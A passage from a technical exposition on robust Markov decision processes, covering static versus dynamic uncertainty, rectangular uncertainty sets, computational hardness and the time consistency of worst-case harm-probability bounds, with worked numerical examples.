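The agreement covers one reachability probability at a time. Chen and colleagues also considered PCTL, a logic that can combine several statements about probabilities. An example is the statement "the probability of harm is at most 2%, and the probability of harm is at least 10%" for the policy "always fast", whose probability of harm ranges from 1.6% to 11.8%. Under the static reading, a single chain must satisfy the whole statement, and none does. Under the dynamic reading, as Chen and colleagues define it, each half may use its own choice of probabilities, so the statement holds.

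The static reading is also harder to compute with. Chen and colleagues showed that checking a PCTL statement takes polynomial time under the dynamic reading, but under the static reading it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given number. When they wrote, whether the sum-of-square-roots problem is in NP had been an open question since 1976.

### A finite horizon can separate them

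With a deadline, the chance of harm from a state can depend on how much time is left, so nature's best choice may change from one visit to the next. Suppose the system moves from state s to A with probability q and to B with probability 1 − q, where nature can choose any q from 0 to 1. From A, the next step leads to harm with probability 0.5 and otherwise to permanent safety. From B, it leads to harm with probability 0.1 and otherwise back to s.

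Within four steps the system can visit s and then move on at most twice. If q is fixed, the probability of harm is

0.5q + (1 − q) · [0.1 + 0.9 · (0.5q + 0.1(1 − q))] = 0.19 + 0.67q − 0.36q²

This is highest at q = 0.67 / 0.72, or about 0.93, where it equals 0.502. If q may change, nature can achieve a higher value by choosing B on the first visit and A on the second. The first visit then contributes 0.1 and the second contributes 0.9 · 0.5, for a total of 0.55.

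B leads to harm more slowly than A, but it gives nature another chance to cause it. With three steps left after the first move, the probability of harm is 0.55 from B and 0.5 from A. With one step left, it is 0.1 from B and still 0.5 from A. A static adversary has to use the same q in both situations, so it must choose a compromise.

| Horizon | Highest probability of harm, q fixed | Highest probability of harm, q may change |
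|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 steps | 50.2% | 55.0% |
| 6 steps | 51.0% | 59.5% |
| 20 steps | 65.5% | 80.6% |
| 100 steps | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% |

The gap grows to 15 percentage points at twenty steps and then closes. With no deadline, nature can choose B every time, and harm is certain to happen eventually.

A finite horizon doesn't always make the two bounds differ. In the machine example, H is the most harmful successor, G the least, and N or F in between, however many steps remain. The same distribution is therefore worst at every step, and the earlier finite-horizon figures for "always fast" hold under both assumptions. The two bounds can differ only if the worst distribution at some state depends on the time left and the run can return to that state.

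The literature is not entirely reliable on this point. Suilen and colleagues write that the distinction matters only in cyclic models with an infinite horizon. The example needs its cycle, but its horizon is finite. Bovy and colleagues credit Iyengar with proving that the two assumptions agree for finite horizons too, but the lemma in Iyengar's report version covers only the infinite discounted case. The finite-horizon claim is true if the model has a separate uncertainty set for every time step, as Iyengar's own finite-horizon model does. The distinction then disappears because nature never chooses from the same set twice.

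The distinction between static and dynamic uncertainty also matters when a deadline is modelled by adding a clock to the state. "In s with four steps left" and "in s with two steps left" become different states, and an algorithm that treats their unknown probabilities as independent implicitly switches from static to dynamic uncertainty. The resulting bound is still valid but may be loose. Computing the exact static bound is harder because it requires maximising a polynomial in the unknown probabilities. In the example, the polynomial's degree is the number of possible visits to s, which is ten for twenty steps.

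### Policies that remember

Iyengar's lemma also requires a stationary policy. He remarked that stationary policies are not optimal against a static adversary, and that the optimal policies are "universal" in the sense of Thomas Cover, an information theorist who studied investment strategies that adapt to the observed market. This makes intuitive sense because a decision maker can learn about fixed probabilities.

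However, learning can't improve the guarantee in a model like the machine example. A static adversary can fix the worst distributions at the start. Even a policy that knows these distributions can't get the probability of harm below 5.9%, so neither can a policy that has to learn them. Learning can still reduce the probability of harm when the true probabilities are less harmful than the worst case. Iyengar's remark therefore seems to be about a different standard of optimality, such as doing nearly as well as the best policy in hindsight.

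### Imprecise Markov chains

The same question also arose in imprecise probability, the branch of probability theory that works with credal sets. Hartfiel and Seneta began studying "Markov set-chains" in the early 1980s. In *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour*, De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008) define an imprecise Markov chain by assigning each current state a credal set for the next state. They compute bounds by working backwards from the final step, using what amounts to the robust update for a model without actions.

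They also proved that, under fairly weak conditions, the credal set for the state after n steps approaches a limit that doesn't depend on where the chain started. This result is useful for systems that run indefinitely, but it doesn't apply to a model with both a permanent harm state and a permanent safe state, where the starting point always matters.

In an ordinary Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. This property can be extended to credal sets in more than one way. Under epistemic irrelevance, once the current state is known, learning about earlier states doesn't change the credal set for the next state. The true distribution may still depend on earlier states, as long as it stays inside the set. Strong independence also requires every process in the set to be a Markov chain. In a Markov set-chain, each chain's transition probabilities may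 still change over time. The most restrictive version allows only homogeneous chains, whose transition probabilities never change.

In the four-step example, the homogeneous version gives 0.502 and the other two give 0.55. Nature's best strategy there depends only on the current state and the time left, so a Markov chain with changing probabilities can represent it. Letting nature also use the earlier history would not change the result.

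*Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Krak, T'Joens and De Bock, 2019) shows that, when there is no deadline, three models give the same upper and lower probabilities of ever reaching a set of states, and the same upper and lower expected times to reach it. The first model contains only homogeneous chains, the second contains every process compatible with epistemic irrelevance, and the third is Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic model, which derives probabilities from rational betting in a repeated game. The theorem requires the credal sets to be closed and convex, and the choice at each state to be independent of the choices at other states. Krak and colleagues note that the first two models can give different expectations more than one step ahead, as in the four-step example.

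Their result is more general than Chen and colleagues' because it covers credal sets with curved boundaries as well as intervals. They also show that for a fixed stationary policy, robust value iteration started from zero converges to the correct upper and lower harm probabilities for all such sets. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) relies on the theorem so that it can consider only homogeneous chains.

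Krak and colleagues describe the proof for the upper probability as far more tedious than the one for the lower. The difficulty is that nature can pick a distribution that looks worst but never leads to harm. Suppose nature can either keep the system in s or send it to a state C, from which harm has probability 0.5. The upper harm probability is 0.5 in both s and C, so staying in s looks just as harmful as moving to C. But if nature keeps the system in s forever, no harm occurs. A static adversary therefore has to break ties in favour of choices that move the system toward harm.

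With curved sets, there may be no single chain that attains the upper harm probability. Suppose that at each step nature chooses a probability of harm ε between 0 and 0.5, and a probability of reaching permanent safety between ε² and 0.25. Otherwise the system stays where it is. If nature fixes ε = 0.01 and the smallest permitted chance of safety, harm eventually occurs with probability 0.01 / 0.0101, or 99.0%. Smaller positive values of ε bring this arbitrarily close to 100%, but at ε = 0 harm never happens. The upper harm probability is therefore 100% in both the static and the dynamic case, although no single chain attains it. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a homogeneous chain that attains the lower probability but not one that attains the upper. The problem doesn't arise for intervals, because nature has only finitely many corners to consider.

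### When the controller cannot see the state

The agreement between static and dynamic bounds also assumes that the controller can observe the current state. Suppose a workshop has two possible suppliers of metal. One delivers hard metal in 90% of batches and soft metal in the rest, and the other does the reverse. The operator must choose a machine setting for each batch, and the wrong setting causes harm. The operator can't see whether a batch is hard, but can test one batch, which destroys it, before running the next.

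If a single supplier delivers everything, the test is informative. An operator who chooses the setting that suited the tested batch is wrong with probability 2 · 0.9 · 0.1, or 18%, whichever supplier it is. With many tests, the operator could identify the supplier with near certainty and reduce this probability to almost 10%. If the supplier may change between batches, the test gives no information about the next batch. In the worst case, a hard test batch is followed by a delivery from the supplier of soft metal, and the same policy then has an upper harm probability of 90%. The lowest harm probability the operator can guarantee is 50%, which requires choosing the setting at random.

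If the operator could see the metal, they would need no tests or memory, and the probability of harm could be zero under both assumptions. An operator who saw the metal but still followed the test result would face the same bounds of 18% and 90%, so the two bounds can differ even in a fully observed model if the policy has memory. The size of the gap depends on the uncertainty set. If a supplier's share of hard batches could be anything from 10% to 90%, the worst case would be a fixed share of 50%, and the test would be useless in the static case too.

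Bovy and colleagues established the general point for robust POMDPs, which are robust MDPs in which the controller receives observations instead of seeing the state. The controller doesn't need memory in a fully observed model with independent uncertainty sets, and nature then gains nothing by changing its choices. With partial observability, the controller generally needs memory, and nature can gain by reacting to what has happened so far. In their example, the highest expected reward the controller can guarantee is 66⅔ under static uncertainty and 65½ under dynamic uncertainty. The difference is small, and the example's finite horizon can cause a gap by itself, but Bovy and colleagues attribute this gap to nature's use of earlier observations, which also causes the difference in the workshop.

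Static and dynamic uncertainty can be treated as the two ends of a scale called stickiness. For each unknown quantity, a rule specifies when nature's choice of its value becomes permanent. In the drone example, a city might try out different positions for the monitors around its no-fly zones before settling on where to keep them. The probability of detection can change during the trial period but not afterwards, so neither static nor dynamic uncertainty describes it correctly.

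The order of moves also matters. In another of their examples, where the controller sees the state, it can guarantee an expected reward of 150 if nature must choose before seeing the current action, but only 30 if nature chooses afterwards. The gap arises because one unknown probability affects two actions, and its worst value is different for each.

According to Bovy and colleagues, existing algorithms for robust POMDPs make different assumptions about stickiness, often without stating them. Two correct algorithms could therefore return different bounds for what looks like the same model. A user who doesn't know which assumption applies can use the dynamic bound with nature moving second, since it gives nature the most freedom. In the workshop, though, that bound would be 50%, while a single test could guarantee 18%.

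## Rectangularity, or independent uncertainty at each state

Most of the methods and results so far rely on rectangular uncertainty sets, in which the transition probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. Many real unknowns are not independent in this way, because the same weather, supplier or worn part can affect several states at once. Treating such an unknown as separate in each state sometimes makes the bound on the probability of harm far too high, though in other cases the bound stays the same.

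### Three kinds of uncertainty set

An uncertainty set P is rectangular by state and action if it is a product of local sets, one for each state-action pair:

P = ∏ over (s, a) of P(s, a)

Nature can then pick any distribution in P(s, a) for one pair, whatever it picks for the others, and every combination is a transition function in P. The set is rectangular by state if it is a product with one local set per state:

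P = ∏ over s of P(s)

Here a member of P(s) specifies the distributions for all the actions in s together. Such a set may tie the actions of one state to each other, but it may not tie one state to another. A set with neither structure is non-rectangular. (Papers usually write "(s,a)-rectangular" and "s-rectangular".)

The intervals in the machine example are rectangular by state and action. If the modeller knew that running fast causes exactly three times as many faults as running slow, the uncertainty set would be rectangular by state only, since both actions are taken in N. If the quality of one batch of oil determined both the fault rate in N and the chance that a repair in F causes harm, the set would be non-rectangular. Multi-environment MDPs are usually non-rectangular too, because choosing an environment fixes the probabilities at every state.

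The name comes from geometry. In a rectangle of points (x, y), where x and y each lie between fixed limits, the allowed values of y do not depend on x. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, gives an equivalent test. A set of transition functions is rectangular by state exactly when combining any two of them, using one in some states and the other in the remaining states, always gives a function that is also in the set.

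### Why the worst case splits into local ones

For a fixed stationary policy, Grand-Clément treats the search for the worst case as an MDP in which nature is the decision maker. The states stay the same, and nature's actions in state s are the members of P(s). In an ordinary MDP, choosing an action in one state never restricts the choice in another, so an algorithm can improve the values state by state. The same holds for nature when P is the product of the sets P(s), because the local members that the robust update selects in each state always combine into a member of P.

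Without the product form, the local maxima still exist, but there may be no single member of P that attains them all. The one-step update then computes the worst case over a larger set, the smallest product set that contains P. In this larger set, the distribution at each state can come from any member of P, independently of the choices at other states.

Grand-Clément proves that a cleverer use of the same update could not avoid this. For a closed convex set, the robust update gives the correct optimal value for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is rectangular by state. Each non-rectangular set therefore has some problem on which the update gives the wrong value, but it may still give the correct value on the modeller's actual problem.

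### One unknown in two places

Suppose a run has to pass two barriers on different days. The first fails only on hot days and the second only on cold days, and harm requires both to fail. Each day is hot with probability q, independently of the other, and the modeller knows only that q is between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of harm is q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at q = 0.5.

The robust update works backwards from the second barrier, where the worst choice is q = 0.1, which gives a harm probability of 0.9. At the first barrier, the worst choice is q = 0.9, which gives 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. This is more than three times the true worst case, and it would require a climate in which 90% of days are hot and 90% are cold, which is impossible. The lower bound is also too loose, because independent choices give 0.01 when the true minimum is 0.09.

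| Range of q | Worst case with one shared q | Worst case with independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 25% | 30% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 25% | 49% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 25% | 81% |

The loss shrinks as the range narrows, but it compounds over a long run. With ten barriers that alternate between the two types, and q again between 0.1 and 0.9, the true worst case is about 0.1%, while the independent bound is 35%.

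The figure of 25% also assumes that q stays the same throughout the run. If nature may choose q again each day, the correct figure is 81%. Under dynamic uncertainty, each step depends only on the distributions at the current state, so ties to other states never constrain nature. Ties between states therefore reduce the bound only under static uncertainty, and for non-rectangular sets the static and dynamic bounds can differ even when no state is visited twice.

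In other models, treating a shared parameter as independent at each state does not change the worst case. Suppose a run passes through n different states, each of which causes harm with the same unknown probability q. The total probability of harm is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which rises with q. If q is between 0.001 and 0.01 and n is 100, the worst case is 63.4% whether the states share one q or each has its own, because the probability of harm is highest when every q is at its upper limit.

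The bound loses tightness when a change in one shared parameter raises the probability of harm at some states and lowers it at others. If the effect has the same direction everywhere, the worst case at every state uses the same parameter value, so the resulting model belongs to the true set. After running robust value iteration, we can check whether a single value of the shared parameter produces the worst-case distributions at all the states. If so, the bound is exact; otherwise, it may be too high. The result can depend on the policy, since a policy that never reaches the second barrier avoids the opposing effects.

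When the worst-case parameter value differs between states, the best policy can depend on how the run starts. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a parameter p governs two states, and the worst case is p = 1 in the first and p = 0 in the second. If the run always starts in the second state, the best policy is to always take the action whose outcome doesn't depend on p. If the run is equally likely to start in either state, the same p must apply to both, and the best policy chooses at random between the two actions in the second state. For a related reason, a plan that was best at the start may no longer look best partway through a run.

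### When nature cannot see the action

When the uncertain probabilities for different actions in a state are tied together, it again matters whether nature or the controller moves first. Suppose action a causes harm with probability x and action b with probability 1 − x, where x is between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature chooses x after the controller chooses an action, it chooses 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b, so the probability of harm is 0.9 whatever the controller does. The tie then doesn't lower the worst-case probability of harm, and a set that is rectangular by state and action would give the same result.

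If nature has to pick x before the controller draws its action, the controller can do better by choosing its action with a fair coin. The probability of harm is then ½x + ½(1 − x), which is 0.5 for every x. Nature still knows the policy, so a controller that always takes a faces a worst case of 0.9, as before. If the controller takes a with probability ρ ≥ ½, the worst case is 0.1 + 0.8ρ, which is lowest at ρ = ½.

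Randomised policies matter for sets that are rectangular by state only, because one choice by nature applies to several actions and a mixture can hedge between them. When nature can choose separately for each action, each action has its own worst-case value. A mixture then has the average of those values, which is never below the smallest. Grand-Clément shows that, for discounted reward, the number of actions worth mixing in a state is at most one more than the dimension of the state's local set. In the example, x determines everything in the local set, so the set has one dimension and two actions are enough.

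Suilen and colleagues note that papers on sets of this kind often implicitly assume that nature cannot see the action. For a safety bound, this assumption needs justification. It is reasonable if x describes a fact settled beforehand, such as which of two valves somebody connected wrongly, and the coin toss is independent of that fact. It is not reasonable if x can depend on the action, for instance because a person sees what the controller does and reacts.

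Randomising also has a drawback: its guarantee of 0.5 protects against the worst x but gives up the benefit of a favourable one. If x is 0.1, action a would cause harm only 10% of the time, and the coin toss raises this to 50%.

### Which policies suffice, and when evaluation is hard

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) worked out how these distinctions affect policies and computation in an article also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The table follows the summary by Suilen and colleagues. Each cell gives a type of policy that is always good enough, then the difficulty of computing the worst case for a fixed policy.

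| Structure of the set | Convex | Non-convex |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular by state and action | stationary, deterministic; polynomial time | stationary, deterministic; NP-hard |
| Rectangular by state | stationary, randomised; polynomial time | history-dependent, randomised; NP-hard |
| Non-rectangular | history-dependent, randomised; NP-hard | history-dependent, randomised; NP-hard |

These results are for discounted reward under static uncertainty, and the middle row also assumes that nature doesn't see the current action. A problem that is NP-hard in general can still have easy special cases. In a multi-environment MDP with ten environments, for example, finding the worst case for a stationary policy takes only ten ordinary calculations, one per environment. For non-convex product sets, the worst case still splits state by state, so the hardness comes from how complicated a single local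 set can be.

Convexity affects whether memory helps, because it can make learning useless. The following example adapts one of Grand-Clément's to harm. In the two-action state above, let x be either 0 or 1, so that one action always causes harm and the other never does, and suppose the run passes through the state twice. A controller that tosses a coin on the first visit survives with probability 0.5. If it survives, it can repeat the same action, which must be safe, so its total probability of harm is 50%. The best stationary policy tosses the coin both times and has a 75% probability of harm. But if x may take any value from 0 to 1, it can be 0.5. Both actions are then equally risky, so surviving the first visit reveals nothing useful, and no policy can guarantee a probability of harm below 75%.

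If the uncertainty set is non-rectangular, a policy can benefit from memory even when the set is convex, because what happens in one state is evidence about the unknowns that state shares with others.

Finding the best policy is also harder when the set is rectangular by state only. Pérez shows that deciding whether some policy meets a threshold is then in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With rectangularity by state and action, the problem was in the smaller class NP because the policy itself served as a short proof. That argument does not carry over directly because the best policy may use irrational probabilities, which cannot be written as fractions. In an example by Grand-Clément with two states, two actions and simple rational inputs, the best policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about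 73%.

### Where the hardness comes from

When the transition probabilities at different states are linked, finding nature's worst choice can require solving a combinatorial problem. Grand-Clément presents a proof of this, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that is easy to restate in terms of harm. A guard starts at post 1 and walks between n posts along permitted paths. At each step, an alarm goes off with probability 10% and ends the run. The alarm is harmless if the guard is at post 1 and leads to harm if the guard is at any other post. If there is no alarm, the guard moves to another post with probabilities that nature chooses.

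Nature chooses the movement probabilities to keep the guard away from post 1. If it could choose them separately at each post, this would be an ordinary reachability problem. With the added constraint that the probabilities into each post sum to one, just as those out of each post do, the choice at one post limits the choices at the others. The uncertainty set is still convex because the constraint is a set of linear equations. These equations imply that the guard returns to post 1 after at most n steps on average.

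Given that average, harm is less likely if the guard returns sometimes early and sometimes late, because an early return lowers the probability of harm more than an equally late one raises it. Nature therefore does the most harm by making the guard return after exactly n steps every time. This is possible only if the paths allow a round trip that visits every post once, which is called a Hamiltonian cycle. With five posts, the upper harm probability is 75.6% if a Hamiltonian cycle exists and lower if it doesn't. An efficient method for computing the bound would therefore also determine efficiently whether any given network has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is an NP-complete problem. The controller makes no decisions in this example, so the difficulty comes entirely from working out what nature can do.

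*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a different construction used by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem. It also has only one action, and its transition probabilities depend on unknowns ξ₁ to ξₙ between 0 and 1 that must satisfy shared linear constraints. A very large reward pushes each unknown towards 0 or 1, so nature is in effect searching for a whole-number solution. The barrier example suggests how a model can do this, since the product q(1 − q) is zero only when q is 0 or 1.

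The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the worst case to within an error ε for every model in time polynomial in the model's size and log(1/ε), which is roughly proportional to the number of correct digits.

### Non-rectangular sets that may be easier

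Although the general problem is hard, useful special cases may still be tractable. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* considers sets with a single global constraint, such as a budget for the total deviation from a best guess across all states. Nature can use the budget wherever it does most damage, but whatever it uses at one state is unavailable at the others. With one such constraint, the construction by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem can encode only the trivial question of whether a list of zeros and ones can have a sum below some limit. Their proof therefore doesn't show that these sets are hard, though a different construction might.

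Another class assumes that every action's transition distribution is a fixed mixture of the same few factor distributions, which are unknown but independent of each other. *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) shows that, with r factors, finding the worst case for a fixed policy reduces to solving an MDP with r states, one for each factor, and that some stationary policy is optimal.

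The factor model is easy to solve for harm because each factor has the same worst value in every state that uses it. The harm probability in each of those states rises when the factor leads to more dangerous successors. Treating the factor as a separate unknown in each state would therefore give the same upper harm probability. However, the factor model can't describe the two barriers, where the same change in q raises the harm probability at one and lowers it at the other.

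Rewards that depend on the next state can reintroduce the conflict. With a single factor, every action leads to the same unknown distribution w, and the expected reward can include products of the entries of w. Minimising such an expression is NP-hard in general. Grand-Clément notes that several non-rectangular models keep their good properties if rewards don't depend on the next state. The probability of harm meets this condition because it depends only on whether the run reaches an unsafe state.

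### The case for assuming independence anyway

Replacing a non-rectangular set with a rectangular set that contains it always gives a valid upper bound, since adding candidates can't lower a maximum. If a policy's probability of harm is at most 1% across the larger set, it is also at most 1% across the original set. A policy that exceeds 1% somewhere in the larger set may still stay within 1% across the original.

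Other ways of handling a non-rectangular set can underestimate the probability of harm, for example when an algorithm stops searching before it finds nature's worst choice. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* seeks the true global worst case, but the hardness result means that this can take impractically long. The rectangular bound is quick to compute for intervals, and any error in it overestimates the probability of harm.

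Independence is also the weaker assumption. The 25% bound for the two barriers assumes that the same q applies on both days. If the barriers are in different places, or the season changes between them, that assumption may be false and the true probability of harm could exceed 25%. The 81% bound would still hold. A modeller who ties the two values together should therefore have evidence for the tie, just as for the limits themselves.

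A loose bound can lead to bad decisions. Suppose there is an alternative route with a known 30% probability of harm. Someone comparing upper bounds would choose it over the two barriers, whose upper bound is 81%, even though the barriers cause harm at most 25% of the time if q really is shared. The rectangular bound is still a sensible starting point, because several techniques can remove some of the looseness when there is good evidence that q is shared.

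## Time consistency of the harm bound

If good evidence shows that the two barriers share the same q, the operator can use the 25% bound instead of 81%. But an operator who recomputes that bound partway through a run may find that a different plan now has the lowest bound. A bound is time-consistent if a plan that has the lowest bound at the start still has the lowest bound whenever someone recomputes it later.

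### A plan that changes on arrival

As before, the first barrier fails on hot days and the second on cold days, and q, the chance of a hot day, is between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose that after the first barrier fails, the operator can abort before the second day. Aborting has a known 50% probability of harm.

Before the first day, the operator compares two plans. Continuing has an upper harm probability of 25%, as before. Aborting after a first failure leads to harm with probability 0.5q, which is at most 45%. So the operator plans to continue.

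Then the first barrier fails. Continuing now leads to harm with probability 1 − q, which could be as high as 90%, while aborting leads to harm with probability 50%. An operator who follows the recomputed bound aborts. The operator's policy was therefore "abort after a first failure" from the start, and its upper harm probability was 45%, rather than the 25% calculated for a plan the operator would not carry out.

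Both calculations are correct. The worst q for the whole run is 0.5, since a q of 0.1 would make the first failure unlikely. Once the first barrier has failed, the worst q is 0.1. The hot day is evidence against 0.1, but updating each candidate by Bayes' rule leaves the set unchanged, because a hot day is possible under every q in the range.

This reversal can't happen with a single prior. If q is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the probability of harm at the start is 19.7% for continuing and 25% for aborting. After the first failure, the figures are 39.3% and 50%. The probability of a first failure is the same under both plans, so learning that it happened can't change their order. With a set of priors, the order can change because each plan is evaluated at its own worst q.

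Time inconsistency can also arise when the uncertainty set is independent across states but a state's unknown transition probabilities must be the same at every visit. In the earlier four-step example, a single unknown q applied to every visit to state s, and the static bound was 50.2%. Suppose the operator can abort on returning to s, and aborting has a known 48% probability of harm. At the start, planning to abort has a bound of 53.2%, so planning to continue looks better at 50.2%. Back in s, continuing has a bound of 50%, so aborting looks better at 48%. *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (2013) classes the static models of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui as non-rectangular because they hold these probabilities fixed across visits. It also shows that inventory planning can be time-inconsistent when the planner knows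 only certain moments of demand, such as its mean.

### Why independent choices prevent reversals

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, studied economic decision makers who judge each plan by its worst expected utility over a set of distributions. Their consistency axiom says that if two plans are identical up to now and one will be at least as good tomorrow whatever happens, it must be at least as good today. The barrier operator violates this axiom. At the start the operator preferred continuing, although the two plans are equally safe if the first barrier holds and aborting has the lower harm bound if it fails.

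Their theorem says that such a decision maker satisfies the axiom exactly when the set of distributions is rectangular and each distribution in it is updated by Bayes' rule. (The theorem also assumes that every distribution gives positive probability to everything that could be observed. In an interval MDP, lower limits above zero ensure this.)

Here, a set of distributions over whole runs is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the next step from one member and what follows each outcome from other members. A shared q for the barriers violates this condition because it rules out q = 0.9 on the first day followed by q = 0.1 on the second. An interval MDP with dynamic uncertainty allows every such combination. Epstein and Schneider also show that any choice of one-step sets generates exactly one rectangular set, so a table of intervals determines that set without further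 information about how the steps fit together.

Shapiro (2014), in *Rectangular sets of probability measures*, starts from an inequality that holds for any uncertainty set. With two stages it reads

max over P of E_P[harm] ≤ max over P of E_P[ max over P′ of E_P′[harm | first stage] ]

where "harm" is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The left side is the ordinary upper harm probability. The right side is a nested bound, which takes the worst case again after each stage, as robust value iteration does. For continuing past the barriers, the two sides are 25% and 81%. Shapiro calls a set rectangular if the two sides are equal for every cost function under consideration.

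Equality prevents reversals because the nested bound depends on the later part of a plan only through its later bounds. Lowering a later bound either lowers the bound at the start or leaves it unchanged. There is therefore no reason to change a plan with the lowest bound at the start at any state that the run might reach. Robust value iteration finds a policy that is best from every state, even states that a run from the usual starting point never visits. Grand-Clément compares such policies to subgame perfect equilibria in game theory, in which players act well even in parts of the game that they don't expect to reach.

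The two sides are also equal if a single distribution in the set is worst at every stage, as in the earlier run through many states that share one harm probability. If this holds for every plan the operator might compare, the bounds are consistent for those plans even though the set is non-rectangular, because Shapiro's definition covers only what is "under consideration".

### What consistency costs

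An operator who treats the two days as independent bounds the probability of harm at 81% for continuing and 0.9 · 0.5 = 45% for aborting. This operator plans to abort and does abort, so the 45% bound is accurate. But if q is shared, continuing would have guaranteed a probability of at most 25%.

The extra 20 percentage points are a difference between worst cases. Aborting is safer for any q below 0.5. At q = 0.1, aborting leads to harm 5% of the time and continuing 9%, but at q = 0.9, aborting leads to harm 45% of the time and continuing 9%.

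No other time-consistent bound is likely to do better. Shapiro cites a lemma by Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian that the nested bound is, in a certain sense, the tightest of all time-consistent upper bounds that are worst cases over some set. In the example, a valid bound after the first failure must be at least 90%, and the first failure may have a probability of 90%. To be consistent, the operator must then multiply the two figures.

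Epstein and Schneider illustrate a drawback of rectangular sets with an urn of 90 balls. Exactly 30 are red, and the rest are blue or green, with between 15 and 45 blue. One bet loses if the ball drawn is red, and another loses if it is blue. The first loses with probability one third and the second with probability up to one half, so the first looks better. If the player then learns that the ball isn't green, the first bet loses with probability up to 67% and the second with probability up to 60%, so the preference reverses. Adding enough distributions to make the set rectangular removes the reversal, but the enlarged set allows a probability of red anywhere from 20% to 56%, even though exactly one third of the balls are red.

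Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic in cases like this one. They distinguish the set of distributions that someone considers possible from the set that represents their choices, which may be larger because it reflects backward reasoning as well as beliefs. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2018) reach a similar conclusion when the available information is a set of distributions. A consistent decision maker may have to use distributions outside that set, though under suitable assumptions those distributions lie within its smallest rectangular enlargement.

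Consistency also depends on what the decision maker learns and when. The original set for the urn is rectangular if the player first learns whether the ball is red instead of whether it is green. Adding a sensor can therefore make a consistent bound inconsistent.

### Keeping the shared probability

An operator with good evidence for a shared q may want to keep the 25% guarantee, and can do so by committing to the first plan and never recomputing. This makes most sense when the same rule will govern many runs, because then the overall frequency of harm matters more than the risk in any one run. But after a first failure, the operator must accept a risk of up to 90% when a 50% alternative is available. The operator also can't use any option that wasn't included in the plan.

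Robust control in economics, developed by Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, uses a different method to keep the chosen plan the best one over time. As Epstein and Schneider describe it, the planner finds the worst distribution for that plan and later keeps only distributions at least as close to a reference model as the worst one. This discards distributions that no observation ruled out, and the rankings of other plans can still reverse.

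Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision making by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, instead changes how the set is updated. For each candidate, the planner keeps the probability that it gave to the observations so far, without rescaling it to one. The planner also keeps the value that the candidate assigned to the branches that did not happen. In terms of harm, the score of a plan is

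max over candidates of (probability of reaching this point · probability of harm from here + harm in the branches not taken)

After the first barrier fails, the probability of reaching this point is q, and the branch not taken contributes no harm. Continuing therefore scores q(1 − q), or at most 25%, and aborting scores at most 45%. These are the original figures, so the planner continues. (Kosoy and Appel rescale the scores afterwards, which doesn't affect the ranking. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, two economists, had an equivalent update rule in 1993.)

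Unlike simple commitment, this method lets the planner evaluate options that appear later. If somebody finds an emergency exit with a 20% probability of harm, its score is 0.9 · 0.2 = 18%, so the planner takes it.

One drawback is that decisions can depend on events that are no longer possible. Suppose that if the first barrier had held, the run would have faced a different hazard with a 60% probability of harm. Continuing then scores up to 64% and aborting up to 59%, so the planner aborts at the second barrier because of a hazard it has already avoided. The score also does not bound the probability of harm from the current point onward, which may be 90% when the score is 25%. Anyone who needs the current risk has to compute it separately.

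The operator could also accept the reversal. This is reasonable when the current run matters more than the average over runs, such as when people are on board. Aborting limits their risk from that point on to 50%, whatever q is. But an operator who doesn't anticipate the reversal can make a bad choice at the start. Suppose a detour has a known 30% probability of harm. The operator rejects it because the bound for the barriers is 25%, sets out for the barriers, and then aborts after a first failure. This policy has a bound of 45%, so an operator who foresees the reversal takes the detour instead.

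| Approach | After a first failure | Bound at the start | With a 30% detour available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the days as independent | abort | 45% | detour, 30% |
| Commit to the first plan | continue | 25% | barriers, 25% |
| Infra-Bayesian update | continue | 25% | barriers, 25% |
| Reverse without foreseeing it | abort | 25% claimed, 45% correct | barriers, 45% |
| Reverse and foresee it | abort | 45% | detour, 30% |

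The table assumes that q is actually shared. Only the fourth row is clearly unacceptable for a safety claim, because the bound it states is for a policy that the controller won't follow.

### How a consistent bound moves during a run

A time-consistent bound can still rise. In the machine example, the policy "always slow" has an upper harm probability of 5.9% in N and 18.8% in F, so the bound more than triples when a fault occurs. The bound rises because the machine's state has changed, and running slow is still the best plan.

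However, the bound can't rise on average. Under the worst distribution for a slow step, the machine goes to H with probability 0.04, where the bound is 1, to F with probability 0.10, where it is 0.188, and otherwise to G, where it is 0. The average is 0.059, which equals the current bound in N because that bound is defined as this worst-case average. Any other allowed distribution gives the same average or a lower one. For example, the best-guess probabilities give 0.048.

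Probability theorists call a process a supermartingale if its expected next value is never above its current value. The harm bound is a supermartingale under every allowed choice by nature, including choices that change from step to step. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) studies nonnegative processes that have this property under a whole set of distributions. They satisfy Ville's inequality, which for the harm bound becomes

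P(the bound ever reaches c or more) ≤ initial bound / c

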